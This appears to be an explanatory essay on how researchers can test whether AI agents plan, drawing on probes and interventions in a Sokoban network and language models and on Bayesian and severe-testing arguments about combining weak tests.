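An agent that looks up its actions in a table of a planner's actions forms no plans, so it does not meet the definition of planning used here. Whoever filled in the table did the planning beforehand. McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, argues that such a table could be an optimised version of a computer model of a mind, and that we should then credit it with whatever mental states we would credit to the original. He may be right about some mental states, but if the optimisation has replaced every comparison of options with a stored answer, the table does not plan when it acts.

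### Why a table is not a practical rival

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that the table is logically possible but argues that we can rule it out in practice by limiting the agent's storage. If ten different things can happen after each action, a 30-step table needs about 10³⁰ entries, and a 60-step table needs 10⁶⁰. An agent with a realistic amount of memory cannot store that many, so if it copes with whatever happens, it must be working out at least some of its responses.

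The agent might still have stored answers to only the questions that researchers happened to ask. Shieber shows that random sampling makes this very unlikely. If an agent can answer fewer than half of all possible questions, and a tester draws *k* questions at random from the full set, the probability that the agent gets more than three-quarters of the sample right is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

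The same reasoning applies to Sokoban. There are about 17 trillion ways to place four boxes, four targets and a player on different squares of an eight-by-eight grid, even before adding walls. Bush and colleagues trained their network on 250 million moves. Even if every move had shown it a new arrangement, it would have seen only about one in 70,000, so a network that solves most new levels is not looking up stored solutions.

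However, limited storage and new situations rule out only the table, because a good rule of thumb takes little space and works in situations the agent has never met. For example, one sentence is enough to state a rule that solves every Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

### What competence at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Behaviour can therefore reveal something about what an agent has learned. The model consists of estimates of the environment's *transition probabilities*, the chance of each possible next state after each action.

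The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent can make mistakes, but it must achieve every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

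The proof gives the agent either-or goals and uses its choices to estimate the probabilities. For example, suppose the robot has an unknown chance of slipping each time it crosses a patch of ice. Its goal is to cross 100 times with either at most *r* slips or more than *r* slips, and it must commit to one option with its first move. A competent robot will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is very low and "at most *r*" when *r* is very high. If it switches at about *r* = 30, the researchers can infer, without looking inside the robot, that its chance of slipping is close to 30%.

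If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.3 and a maximum failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.68 for goals with two sub-goals, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. The bound is therefore almost useless for short goals but quite tight for long ones. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals do not need a model. Even if such an agent is optimal, nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its choices.

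The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error was lower for agents that could handle longer goals.

The theorem does not establish whether the agent plans. It applies to any sufficiently competent agent, including one that looks up its actions in an enormous table, since researchers could recover the same probabilities from the table's entries. Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning. To meet the second condition for planning, an agent needs some way of predicting consequences, and the theorem shows only that the agent contains the necessary information.

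The assumptions also exclude many of the tests described so far. In Sokoban, a player can't get a box out of a corner, so some states can't be reached from others. Agents that use computers usually see only part of the state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to partly hidden environments, provided the environment can be restarted. Success at one long task, such as running a simulated company, does not show competence at the range of goals the theorem requires.

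### Reading a Sokoban network's future moves

To find out whether an agent uses its predictions, researchers have to look inside it. Bush and colleagues did this with their Sokoban network. They guessed that a network that plans would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each is labelled up, down, left or right, or "never" if the move doesn't happen again. The labels describe the future, so the researchers could fill them in only after watching the whole game.

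They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read particular information from a network's internal activity. Each layer of this network's memory holds 32 numbers for every square on the board. The simplest probe receives only the 32 numbers for one square and scores each of the five labels with a weighted sum of them. It has just 160 adjustable weights, so it has little capacity to work out the future by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted both kinds of label far better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity.

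Even if a probe can predict an agent's future actions from its internal activity, the agent may not be planning. A probe attached to the habitual robot could predict its moves a thousand days ahead almost perfectly, because the robot always goes north. Anything that determines what an agent will do can help a probe predict it, whether or not the agent has considered the future. A network may also hold information that it never uses, and a powerful enough probe might do the planning itself.

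Bush and colleagues therefore watched how the predictions changed as the network computed. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a gap. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network started with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it switched a box's route to a different target.

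These revisions are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, the second condition for planning, but they are selected examples, and a route can change without any evaluation. The researchers also made the network wait five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the routes increasingly matched its later moves. This suggests the benefit of waiting, described earlier, comes at least partly from working out a better route.

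### Changing the plan

To test the third condition, that the plan influences what the agent does, Bush and colleagues used an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. If *g* is the network's activity for a square and *w* is the set of weights that the probe uses for a label, they changed the activity to

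*g*′ = *g* + *w*.

The intervention pushes the network towards representing a square with a chosen label. The researchers tested it on 200 levels where the player had two routes to walk and 200 where a box had two routes to a target. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and gave one square the direction that leads onto the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of a similar size.

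| Layer changed | Player takes long route: probe weights | Player takes long route: random weights | Box takes long route: probe weights | Box takes long route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Interventions like these are stronger evidence than probes because they test whether the information affects behaviour. If the predicted route were only a by-product of the network's computation, changing it should not change where the player goes. The comparison with random weights also matters, because any large enough disturbance might change the route. Results with random weights varied a lot between repetitions, but the probe's weights did better in every layer, most clearly for the player's route.

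Another possible explanation is that the "never" marks, which the researchers renewed at every step, acted like a temporary wall that blocked the short route without changing any longer plan. However, in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded route also changed to follow the long path.

The network's behaviour had left open whether it planned or used complicated rules of thumb. The internal experiments make rules of thumb a much weaker explanation, because such rules do not need to represent a route through squares that the player will reach only many steps later. The network also began to benefit from waiting at about the same time in training as routes became readable inside it. The evidence that it forms plans and acts on them is stronger than the evidence that it evaluates them. Most of this evidence comes from one small network and one puzzle, and Bush and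 colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Planning a rhyme

In language models, researchers have looked for plans about future words. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and normally ended the second line with "rabbit".

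The Anthropic researchers looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable word or idea. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the second line with "a powerful habit" instead.

This is better evidence of planning than a good rhyme alone. A model that chose each word as it went along could also end on a rhyme, but suppressing "rabbit" at the start of the line should not change how such a model ends it. The two active features also suggest that the model had more than one ending available, though they do not show that it compared them by working out what each line would be like.

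Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into two general criteria. Both concern a *token*, a word or part of a word, that the model will write later:

- *Future-token encoding*: while the model is choosing its next token, it has an active feature that promotes the later one. To check this, the researchers convert the feature into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary and see whether the later token is among the highest.
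- *Precursor influence*: suppressing the feature at that early point changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

They count a model as planning if a feature meets both criteria. If a feature promotes the later token but affects the text only immediately before that token appears, they call this *improvisation*. They leave a case undecided if the later token was already in the prompt, or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

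The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Some features responded to sounds in the first line and others to phrases about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Features for "habit" began to matter only at the last word, so the model seems to have found its rhyme only then. Both models rhymed successfully, so their success alone could not have shown that one planned the rhyme and the other improvised it.

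### A few words ahead

Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short programming problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. The model planned some parts of its code and improvised others, sometimes switching between one token and the next. In one problem, it had to sort pairs of items by the second item. The code for this is a sort command, a comma, and an instruction that contains the number 1. Just before the model wrote the comma, a feature inside it was already promoting the 1. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

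In another problem, the model had to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, which it calculated with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. A feature that promoted the 2 affected the model's choice of the opening bracket. Without that feature, the model started to write a different, incorrect solution. In a third problem, a feature for "sort" affected the model's choice of the word just before "sort".

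The criteria may sometimes be too easy to meet. If suppressing a feature damages the model's work at an early point, the model may write a different but sensible-looking program. This could change the next token, the tokens after it and the later token, even if the feature had nothing to do with a plan. The tetrahedral example gives some reason for concern, because Nainani and colleagues trace the feature back to the word "find" in the problem. If "find" came before "tetrahedral", the model's processing of "find" could not have depended on which formula was needed, because the model reads from left to right. A useful control would be to suppress equally influential features that do not promote the later token and see how often that token disappears anyway.

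Even if every example is genuine, these plans are very short. The rhyme was about six tokens away, and the 1 in the sorting problem was eight tokens after the comma. A plan for the rest of a line of code is weak evidence about whether an agent can plan a software repair that takes hundreds of actions. The method is also poorly suited to finding longer plans, because it looks for particular future words. A model might settle the order of its next five tasks without settling any of the words it will use for them. Agents can also keep plans in their written reasoning or notes.

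Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version reliably solved the problems where the later one improvised, but did worse on those where the later one planned. The earlier version still planned, but less effectively, so they conclude that instruction training improved an ability the model already had.

### A navigation agent with a mistaken map

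*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both the behaviour and the internal workings of an agent that takes several actions to reach a goal. The agent used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through grids with 7 to 15 squares on each side. At every step, it received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and chose one move.

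The agent's moves were best on small, open grids and worst in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance, so it did not seem to depend on a particular layout. It also succeeded in every run when it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal.

The agent could be fetching the key because it plans to open the door, or out of a habit of collecting keys. To tell these apart, the researchers removed the door and left the key where it was. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. This suggests that it goes to keys at least partly out of habit, which makes its success with the door weaker evidence of planning.

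The internal tests began with the agent's representation of the grid. A probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares from the model's activity just before it reasoned. The probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the agent's moves against this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. An agent may plan sensibly from a wrong map, and someone who saw only its moves might conclude that it had not planned at all.

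Some of these matches are probably luck. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even a random move has a good chance of being right on a mistaken map. The match rate was 88.4% on grids with few walls but 37.4% in mazes, where there are usually fewer right moves. Overall, the agent's moves were right slightly less often on the decoded map (82.5%) than on the real grid (about 87%), so the map may contain the probe's mistakes as well as the model's. The decoded map is a plausible explanation for many of the agent's errors, but these results do not establish that it caused them.

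### Seven moves ahead

The researchers also trained a larger probe to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. They counted a prediction of *N* moves as correct only if every move was right. Random guessing among four directions would succeed with probability 0.25ᴺ. The table shows the results for activity recorded before the model reasoned.

| Moves predicted | All correct | Random guessing |
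|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% |

After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time. It also predicted sequences of up to four moves better than it had before the reasoning, but it predicted longer ones worse. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the longer route and towards its next action. Another possibility is that the model no longer needs to represent the whole route internally once it has written it out, because it can refer back to the text.

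The probe got all seven moves right about 600 times as often as random guessing would, but random guessing is a very weak baseline because an agent crossing a grid often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose a simple guesser got the first move right 41.5% of the time, then assumed the agent would go straight on and was right 67% of the time for each further move. It would also get all seven right in 3.8% of cases. The probe might also have computed a likely route from the positions of the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues argue against this because a larger version of the probe did not consistently do better. But they trained it on only 3,000 runs, which may have been too few for the extra size to help.

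A fairer comparison would give another probe only the agent's position, the goal's position and the agent's previous move. If the original probe still did much better, the model's activity would contain more information about the route than those three inputs do.

Their interventions did not settle whether the agent uses this information. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect on the agent's move. The move changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so the change in move is not surprising.

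The smaller interventions may have failed because the model stores the same information in several places, so their failure is not strong evidence against planning either. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem. A more informative intervention would change the model's representation of a single distant wall, so that the best first move becomes left instead of right while everything near the agent stays the same. If the agent then went left, and an equally large change to the representation of an irrelevant wall had no effect, its choice would depend on something several steps ahead.

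## How many weak tests add up

An agent could pass any one of the behavioural tests so far without planning, but the explanation may differ between tests. A network may get round a blocked route because it has learned a good move for every position, while a jay may store food in the right room by instinct. Having learned good moves in a maze does not help with recognising an impossible problem, and an instinct for storing food does not help with choosing a tool. If an agent passed a wide range of tests without planning, each success might therefore need a different explanation, whereas planning could explain them all. If so, success on many tests can make planning probable even though no single test is decisive.

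In *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong argument*, Sinick makes a general case for relying on many independent weak arguments. A mathematician by training, he used to look for one strong argument on each important question, but his opinions kept changing as new evidence came in. As an example, he gives six arguments that studying a quantitative subject raises people's expected earnings, with counterarguments to each. One argument is that graduates in these subjects earn more, but they may have been more able to begin with. If each argument has a 50% chance of failing against its counterarguments, independently of the others, the probability that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Sinick accepts that the counterarguments overlap, so he settles on about 90% confidence in the claim.

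This calculation does not apply directly to planning. If an agent does not plan, something else must explain every test it passed, so the rival explanations are not independent of each other. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking how often an agent that does not plan would pass each test.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change the probability of a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

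odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result | planning) / P(result | no planning).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Researchers can multiply the ratios from several tests if the tests are independent both among agents that plan and among agents that do not. This means that within each group, agents that pass one test are no more or less likely than the others to pass the next.

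In an invented example, researchers think an agent has a 20% chance of being a planner, and it then passes five tests. It takes a good detour (likelihood ratio 3), prepares for a later need (2), solves new planning problems (2.5), improves with extra thinking time (1.5) and makes money in a simulated business (2). The ratios multiply to 45, so the odds that it is a planner rise from 1:4 to 45:4, and the probability rises to 92%. No single test would have raised it above 43%.

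The answer also depends on the starting odds. Researchers who began at 5% would reach only 70% after the same five results.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of the path a triangle takes through a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* chooses each move based on its previous move and what is in the square in front of it. An *agent* usually takes the best move towards one of the balloons. The paper starts by giving the two explanations equal probability, then calculates how probable the whole path is under each, averaging over the possible rules for devices and the possible goals for agents.

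When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the path was over 200 million times as probable for a device as for an agent. When it went straight to a balloon, the path was about 940 times as probable for an agent. It took 66 steps to reach another balloon that was only 36 steps away, but that path was still about 98,000 times as probable for an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. Each move in these paths is weak evidence, but the evidence grows quickly over dozens of moves.

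However, the result depends on which versions of each explanation researchers include. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation won by a wide margin when agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but lost to the agent explanation by a wide margin when they could switch goals.

The ratios are also not evidence of planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. This network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" predicts its moves more simply than a list of its weights would. Their devices could see only one square, so they were a weak alternative to the agent. A reactive policy that had learned a good move for every position would follow the same path to the balloon as their agent, so the likelihood ratio between the two would be close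 to 1. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses Bayes' rule similarly and also measures whether a system pursues goals, not whether it plans.

### One explanation for every success

In the example with five tests, the researchers assumed that an agent without foresight would need a separate piece of luck or a separate habit to pass each test. A *shared confound* is a single alternative explanation for success on several tests. For example, the agent's developer may have trained it on many similar tests, and so taught it suitable responses to all five.

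Suppose that an agent that does not plan has a 20% chance of having had this training, and that the training makes it pass all five tests as often as a planner would. Without the training, it passes all five only 1/45 as often. On average, an agent that does not plan then gets these results

0.2 + 0.8/45 ≈ 0.218

times as often as a planner. The combined likelihood ratio is 1/0.218, or about 4.6, instead of 45. The probability of planning after all five tests is 53% instead of 92%.

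The table shows how the probability changes as the agent passes each test.

| Test passed | Likelihood ratio without the confound | Probability of planning if the tests are independent | Probability of planning with a 20% chance of the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 20% | 20% |
| Detour | 3 | 43% | 35% |
| Later need | 2 | 60% | 43% |
| New planning problems | 2.5 | 79% | 50% |
| Extra thinking time | 1.5 | 85% | 51% |
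| Simulated business | 2 | 92% | 53% |

If *c* is the chance of the confound and *L* is the product of the ratios without it, the combined ratio is

1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*L*).

However large *L* becomes, this can never exceed 1/*c*, which is 5 if the confound has a 20% chance of being present. Passing more tests with the same confound could never raise the probability of planning above 56%.

Passing a test that the special training does not help with is much stronger evidence of planning. Suppose researchers write a sixth test that is unlike anything in the agent's training, and a planner is three times as likely to pass it as any agent that does not plan. If the agent passes, the combined ratio rises from 4.6 to 13.8, and the probability that the agent plans rises to 78%.

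In a comment on his own essay, Sinick gives a similar example from business. An investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks good and impressive people are joining. If there is a bubble, it could be causing all four of these seemingly separate reasons, and the investor would learn very little from a fifth of the same kind.

### Tests that share a method

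Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure personality and ability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. They therefore looked for tests of the same trait to agree even when their methods were very different (*convergent validity*), and for tests of different traits not to agree too closely (*discriminant validity*).

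One of their examples is a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. The wheel scores for hunger and thirst had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was about as high as the correlation of each measure with itself when the experimenter repeated it (0.83 and 0.92). But the wheel and box scores for hunger had a correlation of only 0.48. The wheel scores seem to have reflected how a rat behaves on a wheel at least as much as how hungry or thirsty it was. Repeating the experiment on ten more wheels would have made the scores look more consistent without making them better measures of hunger.

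Tests of AI agents can share a method too. Maze, Blocksworld and delivery problems may all require the model to read a list of facts and keep track of changes. To check whether such scores reflect planning, researchers could give many models a planning test and an execution test in each of two settings, a text puzzle and a simulated business. In the execution tests, the model would receive the plan and only have to carry it out. If the planning tests measure a distinct ability, the two planning scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the execution score in the same setting.

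Many weak tests of planning may not add up to strong evidence. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at least as strongly with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. A set of planning tests could easily have the same weakness, since stronger AI models tend to do better at most tasks. Its scores might then mostly show which models are stronger overall.

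The comparison needs some care because two methods can partly overlap. Campbell and Fiske considered independence a matter of degree. Statisticians have since developed more elaborate ways to separate traits from methods, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that they still disagree on the best model.

### Failed and missing tests

Failed tests count in the same calculation as passed ones. Suppose planners pass the simulated business test 80% of the time and other agents pass it 40%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and a failure has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one-third. If the agent in the invented example had failed this test but passed the other four, the combined ratio would be 22.5 × 1/3, or 7.5. Leaving aside the shared confound, the probability of planning would be 65% instead of 92%.

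If passing a test counts in favour of planning, failing it must count against planning at least a little, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. If planners pass a very hard test 10% of the time and other agents pass it 1% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10, while a failure has a ratio of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. Researchers can reasonably treat a failure on such a test as almost uninformative, but not a failure on a test that planners nearly always pass.

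Multiplying the ratios is misleading if researchers report only the successes. Suppose they run 20 independent tests, each with pass rates of 80% for planners and 40% for other agents, and publish five successes. Each success is twice as likely from a planner, so a reader who multiplies the five ratios gets 2⁵, or 32. But an agent that does not plan would pass at least five of the 20 tests about 95% of the time, and a planner would almost always do so, so the correct ratio is about 1.05. If the agent passed eight tests and failed 12, the full results favour the view that it does not plan by about 2,000 to 1.

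In her book on severe testing, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) describes a serious case of selection in medicine. Over 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University in which a statistical model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for them. When checking the model, its developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted it best. When other researchers repeated the analysis and properly separated the data for building the model from the data for checking it, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

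Selection in AI research can be less obvious. A team may discard runs for "harness failure" only when the agent does badly, report the best of three attempts for the agent but a single attempt for a competing agent, or choose tests after seeing what the agent is good at. Publishing in advance the list of tests and the rules for excluding runs would prevent most of this. It would not help with tests that companies never publish, or with surprising successes being easier to publish than ordinary failures.

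### What mistakes add

A test can show more than whether an agent passes or fails. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, point out that different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. They contrast *success-testing*, which asks whether an animal or a machine can solve a problem, with *signature-testing*, which looks mainly for characteristic errors and biases. GPT-4's unnecessary move in Blocksworld was a clue of this kind, and a score that counted only valid plans would not have recorded it.

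Suppose two agents each solve 90 of 100 puzzles that contain traps. One looks five steps ahead, and 90% of its failures are on puzzles where the trap is further away than that. The other relies on learned rules, and its failures are evenly divided between near and distant traps. Their scores are the same, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 1. Now an unknown agent also fails ten puzzles, nine of them with distant traps. This pattern is

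(0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5) ≈ 40

times as probable if it works like the first agent, assuming its failures are independent. The researchers get nearly as much evidence from ten mistakes on one test as from all five successes in the earlier example.

To use this method, researchers need to know which mistakes each kind of agent would make. A rule that becomes less reliable with distance could produce the same pattern of mistakes as a limited search. Halina (2024), in *Animal Minds*, supports signature-testing in animals but argues that the field should also draw more on neuroscience and biology, because several explanations often fit the same behaviour. The equivalent for AI agents is to study the network's internal computations.

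### The case for one severe test

A critic could accept all these calculations and still say that researchers should spend their time on one good test. According to Mayo, a claim is supported only to the extent that it has survived a test that would probably have exposed any flaws in it. If a method was practically certain to produce agreement with the claim, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". Many of the long tasks that agents complete come close to this, because a reliable agent that never looks ahead would complete them too.

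Halina, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, explains the idea with a runner who steps on a scale before and after a marathon. Both readings are 50 kilograms, but the scale detects only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner did not lose more than five kilograms, but no evidence that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, because the scale would have missed a slightly larger loss too. Ten more scales of the same kind wouldn't help. Similarly, if an agent can pass a type of planning test with good habits, adding more tests of that type may not help show that it plans.

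Combining many weak tests also compounds errors in their likelihood ratios. Researchers have rarely measured how often agents without foresight pass a given test, so most ratios are guesses. If each ratio in the invented example is really a third lower than the researchers think, the product is 5.9 instead of 45 and the probability of planning is 60% instead of 92%, even if the tests share no confound. The same error in a single test with a ratio of 45 would lower the ratio only to 30 and the probability to 88%.

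One well-designed test can also provide as much evidence as many weak ones. The five pairs of ice maps described earlier gave a ratio above 600 against any rule that uses only nearby ice, which is more than nine independent tests with a ratio of 2 each would give together. An intervention like the one on the Sokoban network can test whether a plan causes the behaviour, which no number of high scores could show.

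Mayo would also object to the starting odds, because *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2019) treats finding well-tested claims and finding highly probable claims as different goals. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed before they had tested for it well, in about 2012. Likewise, people may have good reason to think that a new model plans, because similar models do, before anyone has run a test that could have shown otherwise. A probability of 92% does not show whether the claim that the model plans has been well tested.

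### Why many tests still help

Researchers can test a claim severely by combining several results. In Mayo's example, she weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip. All three show a gain of at least four pounds, but none shows any change in the weight of three one-pound books. Any one scale might be faulty, but it would be a very strange coincidence if all three weighed the books correctly but not her. She uses the term *lift-off* for a conclusion that is more reliable than any single piece of evidence for it.

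Much of the strength of this argument comes from the books, because Mayo already knows their weight. Researchers could check tests of planning in a similar way by giving them to programs whose methods they know, such as a search program, a greedy policy, and a network trained to react to each position. The pass rates would give measured likelihood ratios instead of guesses. If a program without foresight passed every test, that would reveal a shared confound. The fixed-rule program in CEO-Bench, which did better than most of the models, is a small example of such a check.

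Halina defends combining tests in a related debate about whether animals understand what others see and intend. Each new prediction gives the hypothesis that they do another chance to fail, so a false hypothesis would be unlikely to survive many varied experiments. Sceptics reply that the animals might be following a different rule about visible behaviour in each experiment. Halina answers that this explanation fits negative results as well as positive ones, so the experiments do not test it. To treat such a rule as a confound, sceptics need independent evidence that the animals have it.

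That reply is less convincing for neural networks, because there is often independent evidence for the rival explanations. Some solutions to benchmark problems have leaked into training data, and networks can learn to reach a goal without any sign of planning a path. Careful experiments do not remove this problem, as the waiting tests in Sokoban showed.

Interventions avoid much of this problem, but the Sokoban intervention covered only one small network and one puzzle. Outside researchers also usually can't alter the internal activity of the most capable commercial models, but they can often give them new tasks. A varied set of behavioural tests is therefore sometimes the best evidence available, and it covers more situations than a single experiment.

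Severe tests also fit into Bayes' rule, because passing one gives a large likelihood ratio. If researchers have run five tests that an agent with special training could pass, the next should be one that such an agent would probably fail. To choose it, they need to know which rival explanations the earlier tests all left open.

### Which explanations the tests share

The table shows whether each rival explanation could account for success on the usual form of each test. "Sometimes" means the answer depends on details such as whether the problems are new or whether the agent can run code.

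Success on most of the behavioural tests could also be explained by a learned rule that works without lookahead, but the rule may differ from test to test. A rule for getting round barriers is different from a rule for recognising hopeless positions, and a small network trained on one puzzle may have learned only one of them. A large language model has trained on text about almost every kind of problem, so it may have learned useful rules for all of these tests. For such a model, passing several more tests that learned rules could explain adds little evidence of planning, while paired problems and internal interventions can add much more.

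| Kind of test | Remembered solution | Learned rule without lookahead | Steps supplied by the prompt or harness | Better accuracy or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reward or blocked route | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Preparing for a later need | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Task that one wrong step ruins | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Long task or simulated business | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
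| Improvement with extra thinking time | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New or disguised planning problem | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Recognising an unsolvable problem | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Keeping to a written plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Paired problems that differ only far ahead | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Changing the plan inside the model | No | Rarely | No | No |
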